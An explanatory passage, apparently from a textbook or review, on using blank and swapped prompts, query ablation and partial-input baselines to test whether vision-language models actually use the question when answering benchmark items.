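# Blank and irrelevant prompts as controls: testing whether a vision-language model uses the question

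## What removing the question can show

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and produces text, a choice among options, a location in the picture or, in a robot, an action. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers. A typical item has a picture, a question about it and often a few answer options. The model's score is the share of items it gets right.

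A high score does not by itself show that the model understood the question and found the answer in the picture, because the score counts right answers however the model arrives at them. Evaluators therefore rerun the test with part of the input missing. With blank and irrelevant prompts, they keep the picture but delete the question or replace it with an unrelated one, then compare the new score with the original.

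### How a picture and a question reach the answer

In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) splits a vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A language model takes the text and generates the answer. A fusion mechanism connects the two, so the answer can depend on the picture.

The language model works on text tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and picture tokens, each a vector that summarises one region of the picture. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then gives the remaining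 256 vectors the same width as the language model's own vectors. A question such as "What colour is the bus?" adds perhaps half a dozen text tokens to those 256.

From that point on there is a single stream. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one recent model, describes the whole arrangement as ordinary next-token prediction in which some of the tokens happen to come from a picture. Write v for the picture tokens, x for the text tokens of the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. At each step the model computes

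p(yᵢ | v, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next answer token given the picture, the prompt and the answer so far. Training corrects the network only for its errors on text tokens, never for failing to predict the picture.

The output of this formula need not change when x or v changes. If the picture alone determines most of the answers in the training data, a network that makes little use of x can fit those data almost as well as one that makes full use of it. Every vision-language model has a language pathway, the route from the text tokens onward by which the question or instruction can affect the output. An evaluator has to measure how much of a given score depends on that pathway.

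### One item, four conditions

A photograph shows a street with a purple bus, grey tarmac, green trees and a white van. The question is "What colour is the bus?" and the options are purple, orange, turquoise and pink. The test's author intended the model to find the bus and name its colour, but a model could also answer correctly without the question. All four options are colours, so the item must be about the colour of something, and purple is the only option that appears in the photograph. A model that chose purple this way would give the same answer if the question were about the van.

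A shortcut is a regularity that produces right answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Here it comes from the decoys, the wrong options in a multiple-choice item. Changing the decoys to grey, green and white makes every option match something in the street, so someone who has not seen the question cannot rule out any of the four. The photograph and the question are unchanged, but the question is now necessary for identifying the right option.

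Published benchmarks contain both items that need the question and items that most people can answer without it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, showed people the picture and options of real test items but withheld the question. One item asks for the colour of a sidewalk and offers blue, green, gray and brown. The picture contains green plants, blue clothing and gray pavement, and most annotators could not find the right option. Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back and offers bicycle, car, horse and building. Riders on horses dominate that picture, and most annotators correctly chose the horse. The background may well contain buildings too, but annotators could still guess the answer because the horses were the obvious subject.

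Options can also give away much of the question. In a third item, the picture is a map with Wyoming highlighted, and the options are Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne. Anyone who recognises these as state capitals can infer that the question is about Wyoming's capital.

An evaluator separates these routes by running the same items under four conditions. Zhang and colleagues keep the options in all four, as does the table below, which applies the scheme to the bus example.

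| Condition | Picture | Question | Options | What a model can go on in the bus item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | yes | yes | yes | the colour of the bus |
| Picture only | yes | no | yes | which of the listed colours occur in the street |
| Question only | no | yes | yes | which colours buses usually have |
| Neither | no | no | yes | which colour word looks most like a right answer |

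In query ablation, the evaluator removes or replaces the question while keeping the picture and any answer options the same. This is the step from the first row to the second. The question effect is the difference between the two scores.

The last row shows how well a model scores from the options alone. The natural baseline is chance, the score that guessing would earn under the scoring rule in use. For a single pass over four options, that is 25%, but it is much lower under some rules. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) present each multiple-choice item once for every rotation of its options and give credit only if the model is right every time. A guesser then passes a four-option item with probability (1/4)⁴, about 0.4%.

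### The logic of a negative control

Laboratory scientists have long included runs that leave out or neutralise a key ingredient. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guidance paper for epidemiologists, explains that if an effect still appears in such a run, something other than the ingredient must be producing it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a brain stimulation study with a group that received no stimulation and whose motor learning should not have changed in the short term. The response accuracy of some of these people still changed significantly, so a change in the stimulated groups had to be interpreted cautiously.

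Query ablation removes the question, which the task is supposed to require. If the score stays about the same, it does not measure whether the model uses the question. Suppose a model scores 80% with the questions and 75% without them. A system that never sees a question could get nearly all of that 80%, so the score is not evidence that the model used the questions.

The conclusion applies to the score and may not hold for the model. With the first set of decoys, a model that looks for the bus and a model that matches options to the street both answer "purple". The same model may do the first when it has a question and the second when it has none. A fall in the score is also ambiguous. It shows that removing the question made some difference, but a model can react to a missing question without having understood the question when it was present.

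Bots and colleagues require a valid negative control to have no causal link to the result under study and to be open to the same biases as the thing it replaces. Both conditions apply to prompts with little change. The control prompt must contain nothing that could properly lead to the right answer, which rules out "What colour is the large vehicle?" as a replacement for the bus question. Everything else that can raise a score must stay the same, including the order of the options, the answer format and the scoring rule. If an evaluator removes the options along with the question, the score will fall further, but part of the fall will come from losing the options.

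### Removing the picture instead

The better-known control follows the same logic but removes the picture and keeps the text. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a model that was using the picture should then fail, while one that relied on the wording and general knowledge should keep much of its accuracy. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when they received no pictures.

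Picture removal cannot detect a model that ignores the question, because the question is present in both runs. Suppose a model only matches options to the picture. On the bus item with the easy decoys, it answers "purple". Without the photograph, it has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. On a whole benchmark of such items, its score would drop from near 100% to about 25%. An evaluator who ran only this control would correctly conclude that the model depends heavily on the pictures, but would be wrong to infer that it answers questions about them.

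A benchmark author who discards every item that models can answer without the picture will probably keep the purple bus item, despite its easy decoys, because general knowledge about buses does not point to purple. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and found this pattern in several designed to prevent guessing from the text, where models could instead do well from the picture and options without the question.

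Removing the question does not show whether an item also needs the image. The sidewalk item from Zhang and colleagues becomes hard without its question, so it passes query ablation. Yet most people who saw only its text answered correctly, presumably because sidewalks are usually gray. To find out whether a test needs both inputs, an evaluator has to remove each in turn.

### Two ways to take the question away

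A blank prompt is a control input that omits the question or leaves only text without task content. Zhang and colleagues, for example, keep the instruction to output one letter and tell the model: "Question text is hidden. Use only the provided image(s) and options." An irrelevant prompt replaces the question with text unrelated to the item, usually a swapped question, which is a real question from another item in the same benchmark. The street photograph and its four colour options might be paired with "Which of these animals is a mammal?"

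Evaluators use both blank and irrelevant prompts because they remove different things. Hunter and colleagues discuss the same choice with coffee. Suppose a researcher wants to know how caffeinated coffee affects blood pressure. Coffee drinkers differ from people who drink decaffeinated coffee only in the caffeine, but they differ from people who drink nothing in the caffeine, the other compounds in coffee and the fluid, which can itself raise blood pressure in some people. A blank prompt is like drinking nothing, because it removes the question's content and usually also its grammatical form, its length and the presence of any question. An irrelevant prompt is closer to decaf, because it keeps a question of ordinary form and similar length and removes only the relevance to the picture.

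Madaan and colleagues argue for swapping rather than blanking the question, because models are rarely given an empty question and their behaviour on such an unnatural input is hard to predict. After a swap, the picture and the question are both still normal, and only their pairing is wrong. In one of their examples, a model picked the symbiotic relationship shown in a picture even though the question was about something else.

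An empty prompt is odd input for the model, and an irrelevant question can bias its answer. If the options include grey and green, for example, a swapped question about a forest could pull the answer towards green and lower the score, a bias that a blank prompt does not introduce. Each control therefore covers a weakness of the other. When the two scores agree, the evaluator can be fairly confident that neither the oddness of an empty prompt nor the pull of an irrelevant question explains the result. When they differ, it would be rash to quote either score before finding out why.

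### What evaluators use the control for

Removing the question can help audit a benchmark. Kołos and colleagues did this while developing a test of Polish language and culture. They gave models the picture and options of each multiple-choice item without the question, and reviewed the items that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. Their repairs included making the decoys more plausible, adding options and, where a single clear answer existed, making the question open-ended. Making the question open-ended removes the bus shortcut altogether, because a model that receives only a street photograph has no list of colours to match and cannot tell that the question is about the bus.

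The same control can be used to audit a model, provided the test items can't be solved without their text. The risk is clearest in robotics, where the text is an instruction and a robot that ignores it does the wrong thing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports robot policies that follow the instruction when nothing else identifies the task but ignore it when the scene's layout does.

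Finally, the control can help show whether text caused a claimed improvement. When performance improves after a developer adds a text input to a component, the developer may credit the text, even though the added parameters or extra training might have caused the gain. *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control* (2024) tests the role of text in a system that steers a robot using visual features from an image generator. It compares a relevant description ("a Franka robot arm opening a microwave door"), an irrelevant one ("an elephant in the jungle") and no text. The relevant description did not improve performance, so the features' usefulness for steering the robot must have come from something other than the prompt.

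## Deciding whether the data or the model is on trial

Before removing any questions, an evaluator has to decide which model to test. One option is a partial-input baseline, a new model trained and tested without questions. Its score shows how many answers a system can get from the pictures and options once it has learned the dataset's regularities. The other option is a test-time ablation, which takes a model already trained on pictures and questions together and removes the questions only during testing. The resulting score applies only to that model.

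Papers report partial-input baselines and test-time ablations in nearly the same words ("60% without the question"), so a reader has to check which one the researchers ran. In a partial-input baseline, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe it in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. A test-time ablation changes only the test set and involves no new training.

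### The bus item under both designs

Suppose a benchmark has many thousands of items like the purple bus with its easy decoys, where the right option is always the only one that occurs in the picture. A baseline model trained on only the pictures and options will learn this pattern and score close to 100%. Suppose also that a finished model finds the bus and names its colour whenever it has the question. When an ablation removes the question, this model may reply that there is nothing to answer, which counts as wrong. The baseline shows a serious flaw in the benchmark, but the ablation gives no sign that the finished model exploited it.

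The opposite can also happen, with a weak baseline missing a real flaw that the finished model can exploit. Suppose the benchmark has only two hundred such items. A network trained from scratch on so few pictures may never learn which pixels go with the word "purple", and will then score about 25%. A large pretrained model already links colour words to colours, so it can choose purple without the question and score close to 100%.

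*UniMod* (2026) reports results for both designs on the same glaucoma dataset, which pairs images with text. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on the text alone scored 0.814, and one trained on the images alone scored 0.734. A model trained on both scored 0.685 with only the text at test time and 0.662 with only the images. An evaluator who ran only this ablation would have badly underestimated how well the text alone predicts glaucoma.

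Part of the shortfall may arise because the reduced input is unfamiliar to the model. *BASED-XAI* (2022) cites a warning from Hooker and colleagues that, without retraining, a drop in score may mean either that the missing part was informative or only that the model had not been trained on such inputs. Retraining resolves this ambiguity, but it produces a different network from the one being tested.

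### Passages without questions

The best-known experiments with partial-input baselines date from 2018 to 2022, and most used networks far smaller than current models. The closest text-only precedent for removing the question comes from reading comprehension, where a system receives a passage and a question about it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) paired each passage with a randomly chosen question, kept the original answer, and trained models on the result. The models therefore always received a well-formed but useless question. This shows that whether to blank or swap the question is a separate decision from whether to train a new model or test one that is already trained.

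One of their benchmarks was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks whose questions come from templates. The passage-only model scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 by the paper's count, though its table gives one of the 14 as exactly 50%. That threshold is rough because some bAbI tasks have yes/no answers, so guessing would score about half. Comparing the model with the same network trained on the true questions is more informative. The two scored within a point of each other on three tasks, and on a fourth the passage-only model scored 60% and the other 39%.

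Performance on other datasets depended much more on the question. On SQuAD, where the system marks the answer in a paragraph, F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) fell from 79.1% to 14.8% when the question was removed. From this contrast, Kaushik and Lipton concluded that if a paper credits a new architecture with better matching of questions to passages but omits the passage-only score, the gain may come from better passage classification instead.

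### Locating an object without its description

Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) soon applied the same test to pictures in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*. In referring expression recognition, a system receives a picture and a description such as "the suitcase next to the bench" and has to locate the object. In the version they used, the objects already have boxes around them and the system only picks a box. They trained CMN, a leading system of the time, normally, then trained it again with every description removed from the training and test sets.

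They report that the picture-only system had the right box among its top two choices 73.1% of the time, while the full system's first choice was right 70.5% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the picture-only system gets two guesses and the full system gets one. The table below compares the systems with equal numbers of guesses and includes a later dataset, Cops-Ref.

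| Test | Random guessing | Trained without descriptions | Trained with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Ref, one guess | 20.4% | 41.1% | 70.5% |
| Google-Ref, two guesses | 40.3% | 73.1% | 92.6% |
| Cops-Ref, single picture | 6.6% | 27.1% | 75.7% |
| Cops-Ref, full setting | 0.4% | 2.2% | 19.1% |

With one guess each, the full system scored 29 points higher than the picture-only system, so it clearly gained from the descriptions. The picture-only system still did twice as well as random guessing. Cirik and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's design, in which an object could be a target only if the picture contained several of the same type. A lone backpack is therefore never the answer, and a system can learn that without reading the descriptions.

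In *Cops-Ref*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this cue by design. In their full setting, the system has to find the object among several similar pictures at once, with an average of more than 260 candidate boxes. They trained a simple model with its language input set to zeros, and it scored 2.2%. They compare this with the roughly 40% that Cirik and colleagues reported for picture-only systems, but the drop partly reflects a lower guessing rate, which is 0.4% in the full setting and 20.4% in Cirik and colleagues' test. The language-blind model still did about five times as well as guessing, apparently by favouring the kinds of object that are often targets. Comparing it with the model that gets the text is better evidence that the added pictures made the descriptions matter more, because the language-blind score is 36% of that model's score on single pictures and about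 12% in the full setting.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

If a partial-input baseline does well, the data contain a cue that leads to right answers without the missing part. Feng and colleagues argue that a low score shows only that this model found no usable pattern in the part it saw. The data may still contain a trivial pattern that needs both parts.

For example, every question in a toy dataset might be a yes/no question about an object, with the answer "yes" exactly when that object appears in the picture.

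| Picture | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a sleeping dog | Is the dog asleep? | yes |
| a sleeping dog | Is the bus empty? | no |
| an empty bus | Is the dog asleep? | no |
| an empty bus | Is the bus empty? | yes |

For a model that sees only the picture v, the best possible accuracy is the average over pictures of

max{P(yes | v), P(no | v)}.

Each picture occurs once with "yes" and once with "no", so both answers are equally likely and a model that sees only the picture can't score above 50%, whatever its size or training time. The same holds for a model that sees only the question. Yet a crude program answers every question correctly without using the words "asleep" and "empty". It takes the noun from the question, runs an object detector on the picture and answers "yes" if the detector finds a match.

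The whole 50-point margin over chance is interaction, the part of the score that appears only when picture and question are both present. Benchmark authors hope to see interaction, but here word matching produces all of it. Test-time ablation doesn't reveal this either, because removing the questions drops the program's accuracy from 100% to 50%, a large effect for a system that ignores most of each question. A new item would reveal it, since the program answers "yes" when asked "Is the dog awake?" about the sleeping dog.

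Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. They used SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. The gain amounts to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed, which earlier work would have labelled hard. For the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the added word was "camera", and the model now correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training examples involved children smiling at cameras. No person would call "camera" a reason for that answer, and a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect the pattern because half of it is in the premise.

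### A cue in the data may go unused

Even when a partial-input baseline succeeds, a model trained on the full input may not rely on the cue that the baseline uses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI and a related dataset. On SNLI, a version given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, and the full version reached 91%. They then rewrote by hand the context of 600 examples that a simple cue-based model had classified correctly, changing the right answer but leaving the sentence containing the cue untouched. In one example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert went from false to true.

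A model that used only the hypothesis could not change its answer. The full model got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right in seven of the eight kinds of edit. The exception was the change from "neither" to "supports", at 42%, so the cues may still have had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline means models trained on the data might be ignoring the context, and that someone has to check. Their title slightly overstates the case for models in general, since *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that whether models ignore the context varies with the task and the data.

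### Large pretrained models

Recent work suggests that newer datasets can also contain cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applied hypothesis-only classifiers to inference examples written by GPT-4. The classifiers, trained on human-written SNLI, scored 82% and 88% on the GPT-4 examples, against 64% and 72% on SNLI. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of a current type of vision-language model to predict, without the question, whether an item about a picture was answerable. On one existing test set, they separated answerable from unanswerable items perfectly, because its makers had created the unanswerable ones by masking parts of the picture. On the paper's own new test set, they did no better than guessing.

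In a recent baseline without images, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, but it does not show how the leading models reach their own scores.

In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the object-location test on finished models, as a test-time ablation. They replaced each description with "the one" and asked two large vision-language models to draw a box. Accuracy fell from 88–93% to 35–39% on three standard datasets, one of them Google-Ref under its later name, RefCOCOg. On Ref-Adv, a new dataset with harder images, it fell from 52–58% to 21–23%. Ref-Adv images contain on average four other objects of the target's category,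 so the models did hardly better than if they had guessed the category and picked one of its objects at random, which would be right about a fifth of the time.

These models clearly respond to descriptions, and *InstanceBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for systems that outline the described object. But a system can respond to descriptions without following them reliably. When each system was given two different but valid descriptions of the same object, the best system outlined it accurately under both in only 59.6% of cases.

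Multiple-choice tests are less reassuring. Kołos and colleagues removed the questions from the final, repaired version of their Polish benchmark and tested six configurations of strong 2026 models. Open-ended accuracy fell to zero, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 5 to 17 points. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 61.3% to 53.0%, under a scoring rule that gives almost no credit for guessing. The models can evidently find many right options without a question, but this leaves open the issue Srikanth and Rudinger raised, whether they work the same way when they have one.

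### When the two designs disagree

Feng and colleagues' third step is to train the baseline from scratch, but baselines today usually start from a pretrained model, which may succeed through general knowledge instead of cues in the dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate these two explanations by testing the same text-only model before and after training. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score. The gain from training measures what the model learned from the benchmark's own patterns.

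Before training, the model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos, and about 24% on MMStar, whose makers had selected items that need the picture. By a test-time ablation alone, the two benchmarks would look equally sound. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, training added nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the picture, presumably from what it already knew.

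A large model may also work out the missing question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave text-only models just the answer options and read their written reasoning. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 as the "messiest" number. In other cases, the models tried to guess the question and then answer it. On a set of school science questions, these guesses matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model went on to answer correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, a model that works out the hidden question in the Wyoming item has shown some of the knowledge the item was meant to test, so its success without the question is weak evidence that the item is badly made.

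Whether a large model uses a cue seems to depend heavily on whether it was trained on data containing that cue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied language models that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 logs, the last step with written reasoning from the agent was the faulty one 99.7% of the time, so a model could find the error by picking that step. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but left the error in place. Models not trained on these logs lost at most 9 points, while models fine-tuned on them, which had scored nearly 100%, lost between 31 and 99.

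This looks like the reverse of what Srikanth and Rudinger found, since RoBERTa had also trained on data full of cues. The strength of the cue may explain the difference. On SNLI, the hypothesis alone gives about 70% accuracy, so training still rewards a model for reading the premise. In the agent logs, the cue alone gives nearly perfect accuracy, so almost no error is left to push the model towards anything better.

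### Matching the design to the claim

The choice of test should depend on the claim. The claim that a benchmark requires its questions is about the data, so testing it requires a partial-input baseline, meaning a model trained without the questions. Researchers should use the strongest model they can, starting from a pretrained one, and report its score before and after training. If training produces a high score, the claim is false. A low score supports the claim without proving it, and a stronger baseline makes that support stronger.

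Showing that a particular model's score depends on the questions requires a test-time ablation of that model, on the same items and under the same scoring rule. Results from another model, even a baseline trained on the same data, cannot replace this test. Training a robot policy without instructions likewise shows what can be inferred from the scenes alone, but not whether the policy in use uses its instructions.

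Testing whether a model gets its answers from a known cue requires a different experiment, because both designs only remove parts of the input. The evaluator has to keep the whole input and separate the cue from the right answer, either by moving the cue, as Xu and Gao did, or by changing the right answer while leaving the cue in place, as Srikanth and Rudinger did.

A team that releases a benchmark together with a ranking of models makes claims about both, and should run both tests. Computing time is a poor reason to skip the baseline, at least in its text-only form. Brown and colleagues ran it on the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench in about 36 minutes on a single processor.

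## Writing the blank prompt

A test-time ablation replaces the question with a blank, but "blank" can mean at least five things. Suppose the full prompt for the bus item has the question "What colour is the bus?", four lettered options and the line "Answer with one letter." The table shows each kind of blank for this item.

| Blank | Text sent with the photograph | What stays the same | What changes besides the lost question |
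|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | nothing | the picture | the options and the format instruction disappear too |
| Deleted question | A. purple B. orange C. turquoise D. pink. Answer with one letter. | options and format instruction | the options now follow nothing |
| Generic request | Describe the image. A. purple B. orange C. turquoise D. pink. Answer with one letter. | options, format instruction, a request of ordinary form | the model has a different task |
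| Placeholder | N/A. A. purple B. orange C. turquoise D. pink. Answer with one letter. | options, format instruction, some text in the question's place | the placeholder may favour one answer |
| Notice | The question is hidden. A. purple B. orange C. turquoise D. pink. Answer with one letter. | options, format instruction, a readable sentence | the model learns that something is missing |

A chat model given an empty prompt still receives some text, because a chat template surrounds each message with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The template may also add a system message. For example, in the runs without a text prompt in *Cure or Poison?* (2025), the model could still receive "You are a helpful assistant."

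### What each blank leaves in place

On a multiple-choice item, an empty string removes the options along with the question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the question. An open-ended item has no options to lose, but the result is almost certain before the test is run. The open-ended scores of Kołos and colleagues, for example, fell to zero under a rule that requires an exact match, including Polish diacritics and sometimes a particular grammatical form. A model that wasn't given the question could match only by luck, so we can learn very little about the models from the zero.

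Without any text, many models describe the picture. *Cure or Poison?* printed the question inside the picture and sent no text prompt. The models could read such questions, but they often gave a general description instead of an answer, and two of the three needed an explicit instruction to answer the question in the picture. In benchmarks that use screenshots of exam pages, deleting the text prompt may leave the question visible in the picture, so the model may still be able to read it.

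Deleting only the question comes closest to the definition of query ablation, but the evaluator has to check whether this also deletes the format instruction. Kołos and colleagues wrote their format instructions into the questions, so deleting a question removes both. For yes/no items, they add back an instruction to answer yes or no.

The text around the question can also give hints. The system prompt that Asadi and colleagues used for MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, describes the model as an expert in microscopy images, which would still reveal the field if the question were removed. In their runs without pictures, Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate on two benchmarks when the benchmark's name was added. The evaluator should therefore check the surrounding text for such clues.

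A generic request is probably the most familiar of the five blanks to these models, since captioning is a common task for them. But "Describe the image" conflicts with "Answer with one letter", and a model may follow either. "Choose the option that best fits the image" avoids the conflict but instructs the model to take the shortcut that the control is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues gave their human annotators this kind of instruction when an item needed one.

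A generic request is also not interchangeable with an empty prompt. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) reports on models trained to match human judgements, once with prompts such as "Describe the image." and once with an empty prompt. With the empty prompt, one small Qwen model gained 3.2 and 5.3 points on two datasets, while several other models became significantly worse. These models were trained with the empty prompt, so the result does not show how a model without that training would react, but it does suggest that the choice of prompt affects different models differently.

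Placeholders have the longest record of use, as a way to measure which answers a language model favours when its input has no content. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), GPT-3 had to label texts as positive or negative, and it put 61.8% of the probability on "positive" when the text had no content. The paper averages the model's output over three blanks ("N/A", a mask marker and the empty string) and uses the result to correct its answers. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead draws random words from the dataset, as many as an average text contains, and averages over repeated draws.

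Neither strings such as "N/A" nor random words are reliably neutral placeholders. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "entailment", possibly because the two matched. Random words failed on this task too. On a picture benchmark, a random word such as "bus" or "colour" could also reintroduce part of the question.

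Placeholders also differ in how natural they are as model input. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) lists the probability a language model assigned to a standard answer sentence after various meaningless inputs: 0.9996 after "This is an example sentence.", 0.0267 after "123abc" and 0.0008 after a row of slashes. A readable sentence without task content is therefore likely to be a better placeholder than a string of symbols.

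### Telling the model that the question is hidden

Zhang and colleagues published the templates for all four of their conditions, which differ only in the lines between the opening instructions and the answer options. Each template starts with a statement that the model is solving a multiple-choice question and must output exactly one letter, and ends with the options in their original order and the cue "Answer:".

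| Condition | Mode line | Guidance to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | "image + text" | use the pictures and the question |
| Picture only | "image only" | the question is hidden; use only the pictures and options |
| Question only | "text only" | no image is available; use only the question and options |
| Neither | "none" | neither is available; pick the most plausible option; "Guess if needed." |

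A strength of the design is that the full prompt and the picture-only prompt both have a mode line and a line of guidance, so these lines differ only in content. The weakness is that only the prompt in the last row invites a guess. Suppose the pictures are useless and a model guesses among four options but declines to answer 20% of the picture-only items. It scores 0.8 × 25% = 20% with the picture, and 25% without it if the invitation stops it from declining. The evaluator would conclude that seeing the picture lowers the score by five percentage points, when the whole difference comes from three words in the prompt. The simplest repair is to put the same invitation in all four templates.

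A notice can change behaviour in less predictable ways. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without pictures under two prompts. One gave no sign that anything was missing, while the other said the image had been removed and asked the model to give its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower with the notice on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, higher with it in 5, and tied in 2.

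Asadi and colleagues' notice lowered scores even though it invited the model to guess. They suggest that a model uses patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if a picture were present, but not when it has been told to guess. They describe this explanation as inferential, and the notice changed three things at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the announcement. If a hidden-question notice also lowers scores, the picture-only score will be too low and the benchmark will seem to depend on its questions more than it does.

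The parallel is imperfect, because a question about a missing picture is still a complete sentence that a model can try to answer, while a list of four colours with no question is obviously incomplete. But models can be poor at detecting gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a document, and they did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. A notice or visible placeholder therefore probably makes a model more likely to detect the missing question than silent deletion does. Running both versions shows whether that difference affects the score.

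### The unfamiliar-input objection

The unfamiliar-input objection applies to all five blanks, since a strange prompt can lower the score by itself. The objection comes from work on feature importance, where researchers remove parts of an input to find out which ones a network relies on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a model can lose because its input is unfamiliar. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour value, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost.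 This is only a rough estimate of the loss caused by unfamiliarity, because a retrained network may also learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

Unfamiliar inputs can also bias a model's errors in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masked parts of brain scans but left the tumour visible. The classifier increasingly predicted "healthy".

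These figures come from image classifiers and do not carry over directly to a language model with a missing sentence, since language models are trained on many fragments. But there is some evidence for text too. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a detector of unusual inputs often flagged text with erased or masked words as unfamiliar to an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but did not flag text in which another model had replaced the words with realistic alternatives.

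The objection that a blank prompt is unfamiliar input matters only when the score falls. If a model keeps nearly all of its score with a blank prompt, it didn't need the question to get that score.

One reply is to retrain the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares five ways of removing words from a text. Training on texts with missing words made such texts much less out-of-distribution for the models and almost erased the differences between the five methods. The largest difference reported as significant was 2.23 points, with 80% of the words removed. But outsiders cannot retrain a model they can reach only through a provider's interface, and training on question-free items turns the test into a partial-input baseline. Retraining can also distort the results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)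 found that Hooker and colleagues' procedure has a persistent bias related to blurriness when used to rank explanation methods.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a cheaper correction that leaves the model alone. If z is the list of scores the model gives to the possible answers, they replace it with

Wz + b,

and fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the answers on damaged inputs match the model's own answers on complete ones. With four options, that is only 16 + 4 = 20 numbers. Such a correction can undo a general lean towards the letter A, but it has no means of supplying the answer to a particular item. It needs a score for every option, which not every provider returns, and the evaluator should fit it on separate items.

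Another option is to compare several blank prompts on the same model. Most published comparisons of this kind concern missing pictures. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on possessive words with no picture, an empty picture and an unrelated picture. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | No picture | Empty picture | Unrelated picture |
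|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

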